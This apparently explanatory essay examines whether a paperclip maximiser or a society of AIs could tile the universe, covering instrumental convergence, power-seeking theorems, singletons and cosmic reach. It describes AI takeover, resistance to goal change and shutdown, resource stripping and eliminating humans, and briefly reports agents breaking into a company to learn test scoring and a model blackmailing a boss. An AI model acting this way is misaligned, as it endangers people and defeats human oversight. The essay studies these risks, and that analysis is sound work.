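# Could one paperclip maximiser, or a society of AI systems, tile the universe?

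## What would it mean for one AI, or many, to tile the universe?

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Philosophers and AI researchers use it as a stand-in for any narrow, open-ended goal. In the usual story, a single machine becomes far more capable than people, takes over the Earth and then spreads through space, converting whatever it finds. Tiling the universe means converting most of the matter and energy within reach into one repeated pattern, or into the means of making it. Whether one agent could do this depends partly on physics. Whether many AI systems could, and whether they still would if their goals differed, also depends on how they cooperate and fight, which the single-machine story doesn't cover.

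### The thought experiment

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the paperclip into academic philosophy with two short passages in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper is about superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In the first passage, he wrote that such a mind might differ from ours by having a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as manufacturing paperclips, and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the second, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts turning the whole Earth, and then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". Bostrom still thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built a superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care,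 because it could then help against other dangers, such as the use of nanotechnology in war.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, mentioned a paperclip-making intelligence on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, credits him with the first mention and reports that he meant something different from Bostrom. In Bostrom's version, people give the machine the wrong goal, whereas in Yudkowsky's they give it some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks random to a human observer and happens to be best satisfied by tiny molecular squiggles shaped a bit like paperclips. Yudkowsky gave this account years later. His March 2003 post mentions the machine in passing and doesn't explain how it got its goal, so we can't tell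 from the post what he meant at the time. The difference hardly matters to what such a machine could do with the universe. Yudkowsky also used the image of tiling in 2008, when he imagined an AI that takes smiles as a measure of human happiness and ends up "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces".

Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014) reported that Bostrom devised the paperclip example to expose the bad habit of picturing a superintelligence as a particularly clever maths nerd. The same habit appears in Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), whose writer found the paperclip doom "kind of dumb" and asked whether machines that much smarter than us wouldn't understand what we had meant. They might well understand, but they would have no reason to act on that understanding unless their goals gave them one.

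Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this reply into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps to get that. Intelligence, in his usage, is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The thesis is that more or less any amount of this skill can go with more or less any final goal. He allowed for exceptions at the edges: a very dim system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also kept the thesis apart from engineering. It does not follow that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing, even if they knew how to build the intelligence. (Bostrom did add that simple goals such as counting grains of sand would be easier to build in than human-like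 values, but that is a separate guess, and the thesis lends it no support.)

The companion claim, instrumental convergence, explains the danger. Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many circumstances, and he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such values. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For instance, a machine that makes diamonds and a machine that makes paperclips both need energy and ways of moving it around. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, presents this as a claim about what most possible goals would imply by default. The claim does not predict what any laboratory will build, and critics dispute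 parts of it.

Bostrom's own claims were more limited than the popular versions of them, and he has denied expecting the paperclip scenario, as such, to happen. A writer in Scientific American extended his 2003 sentence to a point where, "before long", the entire universe consists of paperclips and paperclip makers. Bostrom had written of increasing portions of space and given no timetable, and in 2012 he added that cosmic expansion would eventually put the remoter regions out of reach. In arguing for unlimited expansion, he also assumed a superintelligence without significant rivals. If an agent cannot rule out other powerful superintelligences, he wrote, strategic considerations complicate matters in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend". This caveat takes up one sentence and a footnote of his paper, but it covers most of the consequences of having many agents.

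### A goal that never fills up

Talk of what a machine "wants" can suggest an inner craving. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, needs nothing of the kind: his maximiser is an agent that outputs whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. He states the goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. His function multiplies paperclips by the seconds they last, over the lifetime of the universe. If paperclip $i$ lasts $t_i$ seconds, then

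$$U = \sum_i t_i$$

and the agent picks the action with the highest expected value of $U$, meaning the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

This is a linear goal. The billionth paperclip adds as much as the first (if it lasts as long), so the agent never has enough. The agent is also neutral about risk. Arbital's entry uses $10^{55}$ as a made-up figure for the number of paperclips that could be made from most of the reachable stars. To an agent with a linear goal, one chance in a thousand of $10^{55}$ paperclips is worth the same as a certain $10^{52}$, if the paperclips last equally long. With money, most people would take a certain million over a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion, because the later millions would do less for them.

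### What "one" and "many" count

The number of AIs in a scenario depends on whether one counts machines, decision-makers or final goals. Bostrom's 2003 definition allows a network of computers to count as a single superintelligence. He excluded corporations and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects; nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. So many machines, or many capable decision-makers, may amount to one decision-maker only if they are integrated closely enough.

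Minds are harder to count when they are software. Bostrom observed in 2012 that advanced programs might duplicate themselves, swap memories and download skills from one another, until the population looked more like a "functional soup" than a society of distinct persons. He suggested that, for some purposes, it would be better to sort the processes by their final values, into "teleological threads", than by body, memory or personality. A million programs that share the final goal of making paperclips would then count as one thread.

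Four arrangements cover the cases that matter for tiling.

| Arrangement | Decision-makers | Final goals | Enforceable bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single system | one | one | no need for one |
| Copies | many | one, in common | no need while the goal stays the same |
| Agents under agreement | many | several | yes |
| Competing agents | many | several | no |

A single system might be a computer complex on the Moon that controls every mining robot and furnace in the Solar System much as a person moves a hand, with the robots making no choices of their own.

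Now suppose the complex installs a copy of itself on each of a million asteroids, and each copy decides where to dig. Bostrom noted in 2003 that once one artificial mind exists, another costs almost nothing beyond the hardware, though he thought efficiency might still favour one large intellect. If a meteoroid destroys one copy, the others lose nothing they care about except its labour. But identical code does not guarantee a shared goal. Multicore and colleagues at one point describe a machine that maximises the squiggles "in its collection". Two instances of that program would have different final goals, since each has its own collection, and they would be rivals. Copies share a goal only if it is about the world, such as increasing the number of paperclips anywhere, whoever makes them.

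Agents under agreement might be a paperclip maximiser and a diamond maximiser that have split the galaxy in half. Each keeps monitoring stations in the other's half and can punish a breach severely enough that neither gains by cheating. (Some writers imagine a closer deal, the value handshake, in which such AIs might jointly adopt a combined goal.) Without the stations and every other means of enforcement, the same two machines would be competing agents. Each would have to put resources into defences and faster probes, because the other might seize whatever it left unclaimed or undefended. The two cases differ only in enforcement, since the number of machines, decision-makers and goals is the same in both.

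The term "singleton" covers several of these arrangements. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. One giant computer would qualify if nothing else could threaten it. So would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also counted a population whose members have all come to hold the same values, which includes copies, because he used "agency" broadly enough to cover shared values together with their holders. He also counted independent agents who follow a single self-enforcing moral code, if the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate action across the whole society. Agents under agreement can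 therefore form a singleton, although a treaty that only fixes a border would probably not be enough. Competing agents cannot form one while they compete.

A single system is not necessarily a singleton. Bostrom would not have called a world government on Earth a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. But he thought one universe could contain many singletons, as long as they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

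Writers often contrast a singleton with a multipolar outcome, in which several powerful agents with different goals persist and none controls the rest. Raemon and Dakara's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines the latter more loosely, as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. A future can be both singleton and multipolar. If the paperclip and diamond maximisers are bound by a strict and well-policed treaty, no single AI has taken over, but the treaty and its machinery of enforcement may together be a single agency at the top. This is a good reason to say which of the four arrangements one means.

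### Three degrees of tiling

The end state can also vary. The simplest is one uniform product. According to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, Bostrom told an audience in Santa Fe about a "bubble of paper clips spreading through the universe". Another is a patchwork, with paperclips in one region, diamonds in another and perhaps something else in a third. One would expect this if agents with different goals divided the territory, or if copies of one agent slowly came to want different things. The universe could also be converted into machinery for further expansion, such as mines, probes, power plants and factories that build more of the same. The 2003 sentence is an example, with space turning into manufacturing facilities, and in 2012 Bostrom described a growing sphere of infrastructure around the home planet.

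A paperclip maximiser's machinery should be temporary. Yudkowsky's formula gives a factory a score of zero, so the agent should eventually turn its factories into paperclips too, and not too late, because a paperclip made earlier exists for more seconds. Small changes to the goal's wording alter this. An agent that counted acts of manufacture, which is how the 2003 goal literally reads, could keep melting down and recasting its old paperclips until the energy ran out, and its universe would end up full of foundries with few paperclips.

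Venkat Arun, in an essay on a University of Texas computer science site, doubts that the result would be uniform. He suggests that rogue machines might evolve inside the larger system, much as some viruses may have begun as escaped pieces of cellular genetic material, and that relentless paperclip production could lead to exploration, conflict and perhaps culture as side effects. This is speculation by analogy, and a maximiser that foresaw the rogue machines would have good reason to eliminate them. Arun still calls such a system plainly catastrophic for humanity.

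The degree of tiling makes little difference to the people alive when it starts, because the conversion begins on Earth. In a question-and-answer piece for Oxford University Press (2014), Bostrom said that most final goals entail sub-goals incompatible with human survival, even though the final goals are not evil in themselves. A paperclip maximiser might have reason to eliminate people because they could switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. The same applies to an AI that would use the atoms for probes instead of paperclips.

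On a wider view, what happens afterwards matters. Bostrom counts as existential both human extinction and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential for a cosmically valuable future. A universe of paperclips destroys that potential because paperclips are worth next to nothing, not because they are repetitive. According to the Salon article, Bostrom has also described a universe full of vats of brain tissue in a state of maximal pleasure. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good would have to call this a triumph, but anyone who also values love or variety would consider it what Bostrom in 2003 called a false utopia, where things essential to human flourishing are permanently lost. Endless machinery is worse than the paperclips or the vats, since it need never produce anything that anybody wants, even a paperclip maximiser.

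A patchwork is the one case that might leave people alive, if at least one of the agents that divide the territory cares about them. Their patch could be very small. Discussing how a friendly superintelligence should distribute its benefits, Bostrom remarked in 2003 that if these are vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. The same reasoning would apply to a tiny share of a galaxy. This outcome could look like a narrow escape to someone concerned with the people now living and their near descendants, but someone who counts all the lives that the other stars might have supported would still call it a catastrophe in which nearly everything was lost.

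## Why would a paperclip maximiser want everything?

A paperclip maximiser has only one final goal, but people expect it to guard its own existence, hoard energy and take planets apart. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, with almost any goal, would by default have incentives to survive, keep their current goals, improve themselves and gather resources. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis refines this claim.

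These "drives" follow from the machine's predictions and don't require any inner craving. A paperclip maximiser predicts that there will be fewer paperclips if someone smashes it or rewrites its goal, so it protects both itself and the goal. It collects iron, sunlight and computers because they help it make paperclips. Each incentive lasts only as long as the prediction behind it. If the machine came to expect that a better paperclip maker would take over its factories, it would have a reason to switch itself off.

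In the online material that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to have preferences about its methods too. It would prefer fast plans, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes 100 years. It would also prefer plans that leave few or no relevant decisions to other agents, and it would want to stop people from building a second superintelligence, with which it might have to divide the universe. All this assumes that the AI can carry out such plans and has at least one goal that a larger share of the universe would serve.

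### Stripping a region that doesn't matter

The resource part of the argument has a mathematical version. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, wanted to answer writers such as Frank Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would simply leave humanity alone. Their model universe consists of $n$ regions. Each region $i$ ends up in some state $s_i$, and the agent's value for the whole is the sum of its values for the parts:

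$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Resources include matter, energy and technology. What the agent can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and its actions may use resources up or produce new ones. The agent follows whichever strategy gives the highest final $U$. It is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is the same for every state the region could be in.

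Suppose an agent cares only about how many paperclips there are in region 1. It starts with 5 units of metal there, and each unit makes one paperclip. A mining trip to region 2 uses up 1 unit and brings back 10. If the agent stays at home, it ends with 5 paperclips. If it makes the trip, it ends with $5 - 1 + 10 = 14$. So it strips region 2, even though it doesn't care what region 2 looks like.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like the mining trip a cheap lunch: it needs some resources at the start but later returns them, as solar panels eventually produce the energy it took to make them. Their main theorem generalises the example. Let $u$ be the best result the agent can get elsewhere without taking anything from a given region. Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region and can spare the starting resources for a cheap lunch there. If that cheap lunch would supply what the agent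 needs for some plan that does better than $u$, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. In the example, $u$ is 5 and the better plan yields 14.

An agent that cares a little about region 2 may still take its resources. Suppose the region contains a forest that the agent values, if left intact, as much as 6 paperclips. Leaving the region alone is now worth 11 in total, which is still less than 14. The forest survives only if the agent values it at more than 9 paperclips. A further theorem shows that the agent still takes the resources whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region.

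An agent that cares a lot about a region may still destroy what the people living there value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy "Bit Universe", in which each region is a string of $m$ symbols. 0s and 1s represent ordered matter, and Xs represent waste. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. If a region has no weight and there are at least $m$ zeros elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all the symbols in the region or all but one. If the region has some weight, the agent leaves at most one 0 there and burns or flips the others. In both cases, anybody who lived there and liked the original mixture of 0s and 1s would lose it.

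This is also the reply to Tipler. The agent may well find more energy in space than on Earth, but it can take both. It would spare the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares find implausible. A square metre of land receives on the order of $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and animals on an average square metre hold about another $10^8$ joules. People could resist, which would increase the resources needed, or they could offer to trade. The agent would trade as long as trading brought in more than force did, which might not be the case if the agent were much more powerful than humanity.

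The proofs are short, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit, and the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. The model assumes that the agent finds the best strategy without error, which is close to assuming that it knows everything. It also assumes that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. The agent is not part of the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its death only crudely, as a state after which its actions have no effect. Relaxing these assumptions would make the maths harder but wouldn't give the agent a reason to leave free metal unused, though a different kind of goal might.

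### Goals that can fill up

Suppose the agent in the mining example wants only five paperclips. The trip then brings in nine units that it has no use for, and stripping region 2 is as good as leaving it alone. The main theorem no longer applies, because no plan does better than $u$. Only a weaker result still holds, that at least one optimal strategy strips the region. So an agent has a reason to tile the universe only if further resources serve its goal however much it already has.

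A linear goal is the simplest example. Another agent might value $N$ paperclips at $\log_{10} N$, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same. It also never has enough but, unlike the linear agent, it is averse to risk. It values a guaranteed $10^{52}$ paperclips at 52, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10^{55}$ at $0.001 \times 55 = 0.055$ (if failure leaves it with a single paperclip). It would take everything it could take safely and refuse long-odds bets like this one.

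The open-ended goal doesn't have to be the agent's only one, either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares about perhaps "ten million strange things". If all but one of these can be fully satisfied, the agent can satisfy them and spend the rest of the universe on the one that can't. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, observes that misaligned AIs in these discussions often look rather like total utilitarians who want to impose a favourite pattern on everything. He points out that the worry about misaligned AI also applies to other kinds of goals, such as curing cancer, which an agent could finish.

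An agent could want everything even if its task can be finished. Suppose its goal is to make exactly one million paperclips, worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It makes them, counts them, and puts the chance of a miscount at one in a million. A recount would cut that chance to one in a hundred million, which raises its expected score by about $9.9 \times 10^{-7}$. The agent recounts even for this tiny gain, because nothing else in the goal competes for its effort. It might then doubt its sensors or its arithmetic, or suspect that somebody will bend a paperclip out of shape next year. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a sensible agent never becomes quite certain that it has succeeded, so it always has some reason to build more checking equipment. It could eventually fill the universe with equipment for checking one small pile of paperclips.

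The reasoning is sound, but its conclusion is easily overturned. For the linear agent, another galaxy means an enormous number of extra paperclips. For the million-paperclip agent, it might only reduce the chance of error from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-31}$, and almost any competing consideration outweighs that. If each recount lowers the agent's utility by $10^{-7}$, for example, the first is still worthwhile, but the second could gain at most $10^{-8}$, so the agent stops after one. Wanting exactly a million paperclips also gives the agent a reason not to expand, because a vast fleet of checking machines might accidentally make an extra one.

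In 1956, Herbert Simon suggested another way for an agent to stop. It can "satisfice", which means carrying out any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. An agent with the goal of making a million paperclips and a threshold of 0.99 could make them, count once and quit. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe, since building a powerful second agent to pursue the goal would also pass the threshold. The satisficer has no reason to prefer either plan.

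### What if nobody knows the goal?

We know a paperclip maximiser's goal and can work out what serves it. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to predict the behaviour of agents whose goals we don't know, which requires a result that holds for most possible goals.

Alexander Turner and four colleagues offered one in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the training of software by reward). An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one, and each further step into the future multiplies the weight of a reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward. The power of a state $s$ is then roughly what an optimal agent could expect to collect from there, averaged over the reward functions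 $R$ that it might have:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the total reward under the best policy. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

A small example shows why options matter. An agent must choose between shutdown, a single state it can never leave, and a room with three states, where it can stay permanently in whichever it prefers. The four final states have four different rewards, and the agent cares mainly about the long run. Across all the possible ways to assign those rewards, shutdown gets the highest one a quarter of the time, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown in the other three quarters of cases.

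Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this. Suppose the first of two states offers every pattern of future visits that the second does, once we relabel some of the states. Then at least as many shuffles give the first state more power than the second as give it less. Moving towards the first is also at least as likely to be optimal as moving towards the second, as long as no third action leads to either set of futures. They also conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

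These results describe optimal behaviour under shuffled rewards. The model doesn't include a training process, so we can't learn from it which goals a developer's system is likely to end up with. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) dropped the requirement of optimality. He found similar tendencies in a wide range of decision procedures that can be directed at different goals by changing their settings, and he argued that useful training methods are often of this kind. He also showed that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. That share isn't the probability that a trained system will seek power, because training doesn't pick settings uniformly at random.

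*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), illustrates this gap with his own values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would be a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most rearrangements of the numbers favour some crime. But a longer list of crimes doesn't make it more likely that he would have become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random.

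He also shows how easily the same counting argument can favour a harmless outcome. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it never returns. If Dreamland is big enough, then by Turner's theorem going there is optimal at least as often as entering either of the rooms in his example. If agents chose according to the number of states, developers could perhaps pacify most of them by telling them about Dreamland. More plausibly, a clever agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will choose, and the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't make it unattractive. A defender of the power-seeking argument would do better to set aside the shuffles here and consider a particular goal. A paperclip maximiser avoids both Dreamland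 and shutdown because it can make no paperclips in either.

J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher at the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy, raised a similar doubt with a different argument. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the work he later published as *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines Sia, a superintelligence whose desires we draw at random. We have no reason to expect her to like one possible world more than another, and knowing how much she likes one doesn't help us predict how much she likes the rest. For any two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

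Gallow derives three biases, which appear only when Sia has several options or several stages of choice. First, if her desires follow a normal distribution, she leans towards actions that leave less to chance. An action that leads to one definite world may be very good or very bad by her standards, while the value of an action that could lead to many worlds averages out, so it is seldom the best. The effect can be mild. In Gallow's example, the chances of her choosing each of three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%. Second, she leans towards keeping her desires. If changing them would make her choose B over A, she has a reason not to change them if she now prefers A, and she usually loses nothing by keeping them if she now prefers B. Third, she leans towards having more choices later. A game might offer her a different prize on each of 100 days and end when she takes one. If she can commit to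 a plan in advance, 99 of the 100 plans begin with waiting.

Gallow finds no bias towards survival, better reasoning, new technology or resources. Survival might even leave more to chance, since a novel and disruptive agent makes the future harder to predict. Some goals also reward restraint. In his example, an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by hoarding resources. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

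The trouble with Sia is her peculiar desires, which are about entire worlds, including how each world came about. She is hardly ever indifferent between two worlds, and she is as likely to hate a strip-mined region 2 as to like it. An agent with a goal that people can name, such as making paperclips, proofs or profits, is indifferent to almost everything else, and the theorem about regions assumes that indifference. Gallow could fairly answer that this brings in information about what the agent wants. But someone who trains an AI to do a job does have some such information, and Gallow concedes that training for a task may make the matching desire more likely.

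Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to preserve what is true in the original claim while assuming little about the agent's goal. His agents maximise expected utility, and their goals are random in the sense that no outcome is favoured in advance and no pattern of preferences is ruled out. He defines a lottery as a set of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power when it can choose from more lotteries, an idea he makes precise in four ways.

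| Position A gives more power than B if | An agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | almost certainly chooses A |
| the same as in the first row, once we swap the names of some outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
| the same as in the second row, once we swap the names of some outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

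Gallow had warned that some definitions make power valuable only in the trivial sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney answers that his results have consequences, because an agent that would gain power in the sense of the second row will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival is also a special case of gaining power, since a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing.

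Real choices are seldom so simple, however, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves each of the other nine with a chance of 1/9. Position B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An "easy to please" agent, which finds nine outcomes perfect (worth 1) and one worthless (worth 0), has an expected value of 1 from A and 11/12 from B. A "hard to please" agent, which finds one outcome perfect and the other nine worthless, has an expected value of 1/9 from A and 1/4 from B. The first agent will choose A and the second will choose B, so no single ranking of the two positions predicts both choices.

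A linear paperclip maximiser would see almost no value in nearly every future, because nearly every future contains a negligible fraction of the paperclips it could have contained. The ambiguity also fades as the amount of power at stake grows. Whatever its goal, an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as it could in any other position, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Convergence is therefore most informative about a lone superintelligence, which is the usual scenario, and he thinks it may tell us rather little about agents with many strong rivals.

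### From useful to pursued

Gallow and Thorstad reject Bostrom's inference from what would help an agent achieve its goals to what the agent will probably pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that the argument for catastrophe requires agents to want enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and that agents might pursue power without wanting nearly that much.

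The argument that an agent will do whatever helps its goal holds for agents like a paperclip maximiser, which has no scruples to stop it. It does weigh fuel, time and the risk of losing what it has, but only by their effect on the number of paperclips. It would go on a mining trip whenever the trip brought back more than it used up, and would stay at home if the trip used up 11 units and brought back 10. The dispute is therefore about whether anybody will build something that resembles a paperclip maximiser closely enough for the argument to apply.

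A love of paperclips isn't enough to make an agent try to take everything. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who like paperclips. They buy boxes of them with their own money, and the rich ones own warehouses full. They may want endless paperclips, but they leave their neighbours' garages alone. In the regions model, they put a high value on region 2 staying with its owner. An AI with an open-ended goal and a constraint like that might fill every space it had a fair claim to and leave the rest alone.

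Thorstad accepts that training will often produce goals somewhat different from the intended ones. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned in this sense but harmless. Disaster requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that wants something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. The experiments he discusses involved very simple systems and showed nothing close to this. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, came to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

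He thinks language models do better because they understand what people mean. To illustrate this, he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he called far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it refused on moral grounds.

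This evidence is weak because it comes from a few informal prompts to one old model, with no count of how often the answer would come out differently. Thorstad notes elsewhere in the paper that a system that wanted to disempower people probably wouldn't tell us. A model's answer to a hypothetical question may also be a poor guide to what it does with tools and a long task. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, apparently to find out how the scoring worked, according to METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. That incident isn't evidence of a paperclip maximiser either, since wanting to do well on one test is very different from wanting the galaxy.

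### Could any machine work out the plan?

Francis Heylighen (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which is that a machine with one overriding goal could never decide what to do. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes $30^{60}$, or roughly $4 \times 10^{88}$, sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{2000}$ possibilities, and outside games and texts there is no limit.

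According to Heylighen, living things cope because evolution gave them many partial values, such as pain, disgust and fear, which rule out most options before any reasoning starts. An agent that judged everything by paperclips alone would have no such filter. If it tried to remove every obstacle to paperclip production, it would have to consider an endless list that includes hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds. The remedies would also interfere with each other. Metal beams keep out termites but rust, and concrete ones rot.

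Turner had answered an earlier form of this objection in his thesis. He argued that the same reasoning would make Hitler no threat to the rest of the world, because planning supply lines to North America would have meant solving optimisation problems that are intractable in general. Conquerors only need supply lines that are good enough. A similar reply applies to Heylighen. Chess programs beat the best human players without looking at $4 \times 10^{88}$ sequences, because they use rough estimates of how good a position is. These estimates work much like Heylighen's partial values, and they all serve the single goal of winning. A paperclip maximiser could likewise use thousands of rules of thumb about rust and termites, and drop any rule that reduced its paperclip output.

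Heylighen objects that shortcuts like these usually depend on the particular problem and don't carry over to new ones. That may slow a maximiser down, but it can learn new shortcuts, and it doesn't need to foresee every obstacle if it can repair the damage afterwards. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that no real system could maximise expected utility. They claim only that a sufficiently powerful system that came close would strip a region of its resources if it could figure out how, and they admit that they can't determine from their model which limited systems would be able to do this.

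His argument is stronger against the idea that today's language models will turn into maximisers by themselves. He argues that they absorb human values along with facts when they learn from human writing, so there is zero probability that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would propose using human flesh as raw material. Zero is too strong, because elsewhere in the same paper he allows that a model might try to save a user's job by digging up material to blackmail the boss, unless its developers had trained it not to. If he is broadly right, a paperclip maximiser would have to come from a different design, or from training that wore those values away. He expects that forcing a single goal on a language model would make it less flexible and less creative. Such a machine would waste some of its resources, overlook others and lose factories to rust, but it would still have a reason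 to go after all the matter it could get.

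## How much of the universe could any AI reach?

An AI could use only the matter it could reach, and the expansion of space is carrying most galaxies away too fast for anything to catch. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculated the limit in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Because the expansion is accelerating, light that leaves the Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Nothing travels faster than light, so this distance also bounds the reachable universe, the region that a probe leaving now could ever reach.

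The region contains about 20 billion galaxies. We can in principle see much further, out to 46.4 billion light years, because the light from there set out when everything was closer together. The reachable share of what we can see is therefore

$$\left(\frac{16.5}{46.4}\right)^3 \approx 0.045$$

Neither one AI nor a billion of them could literally tile the universe. More than 95% of the galaxies in the observable universe are already out of reach, and cosmologists expect that many more lie beyond it. Estimates of the paperclip supply often count matter that is out of reach. *Defect or Cooperate*, an online essay about how rival AIs might treat one another, assumes that 0.1% of the $10^{53}$ kg of ordinary matter in the observable universe could become paperclips weighing 1 kg each. That would make $10^{50}$ paperclips, but only about $4.5 \times 10^{48}$ of them could come from galaxies within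 reach.

Much of the matter within reach may be useless too. According to Ord, 98% of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. An AI that converted every star and planet it could reach might leave nearly all the matter unchanged.

A paperclip maximiser does not need to bring its matter together, because a paperclip counts wherever it is. An agent that wanted all its matter in a single pile would end up with less. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) estimates that such an agent would use up most of the mass within its reach by moving it, and could keep 35%, or only 7.7% if its colonies had spread at the speed of light.

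Every year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, roughly one part in 5 billion of the total. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of the galaxies, 100 million years 2%, and a billion years 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain within reach, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours. He infers that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the probes, or the chance of success, by even one part in 5 billion. The loss of galaxies gives a superintelligence almost no extra reason to prefer fast plans, though a race against other colonisers might give it one.

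Speed matters far more. A probe that travels at a constant fraction $f$ of the speed of light can get $f$ times as far as light can, so it can reach $f^3$ times as many galaxies. At 10% of the speed of light, the number of reachable galaxies falls from 20 billion to 20 million.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within range. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, by showing how easily any advanced civilisation could do this. They used exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows, whether or not anyone can build it today. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does, including making things that reproduce, and that machines can take over any task.

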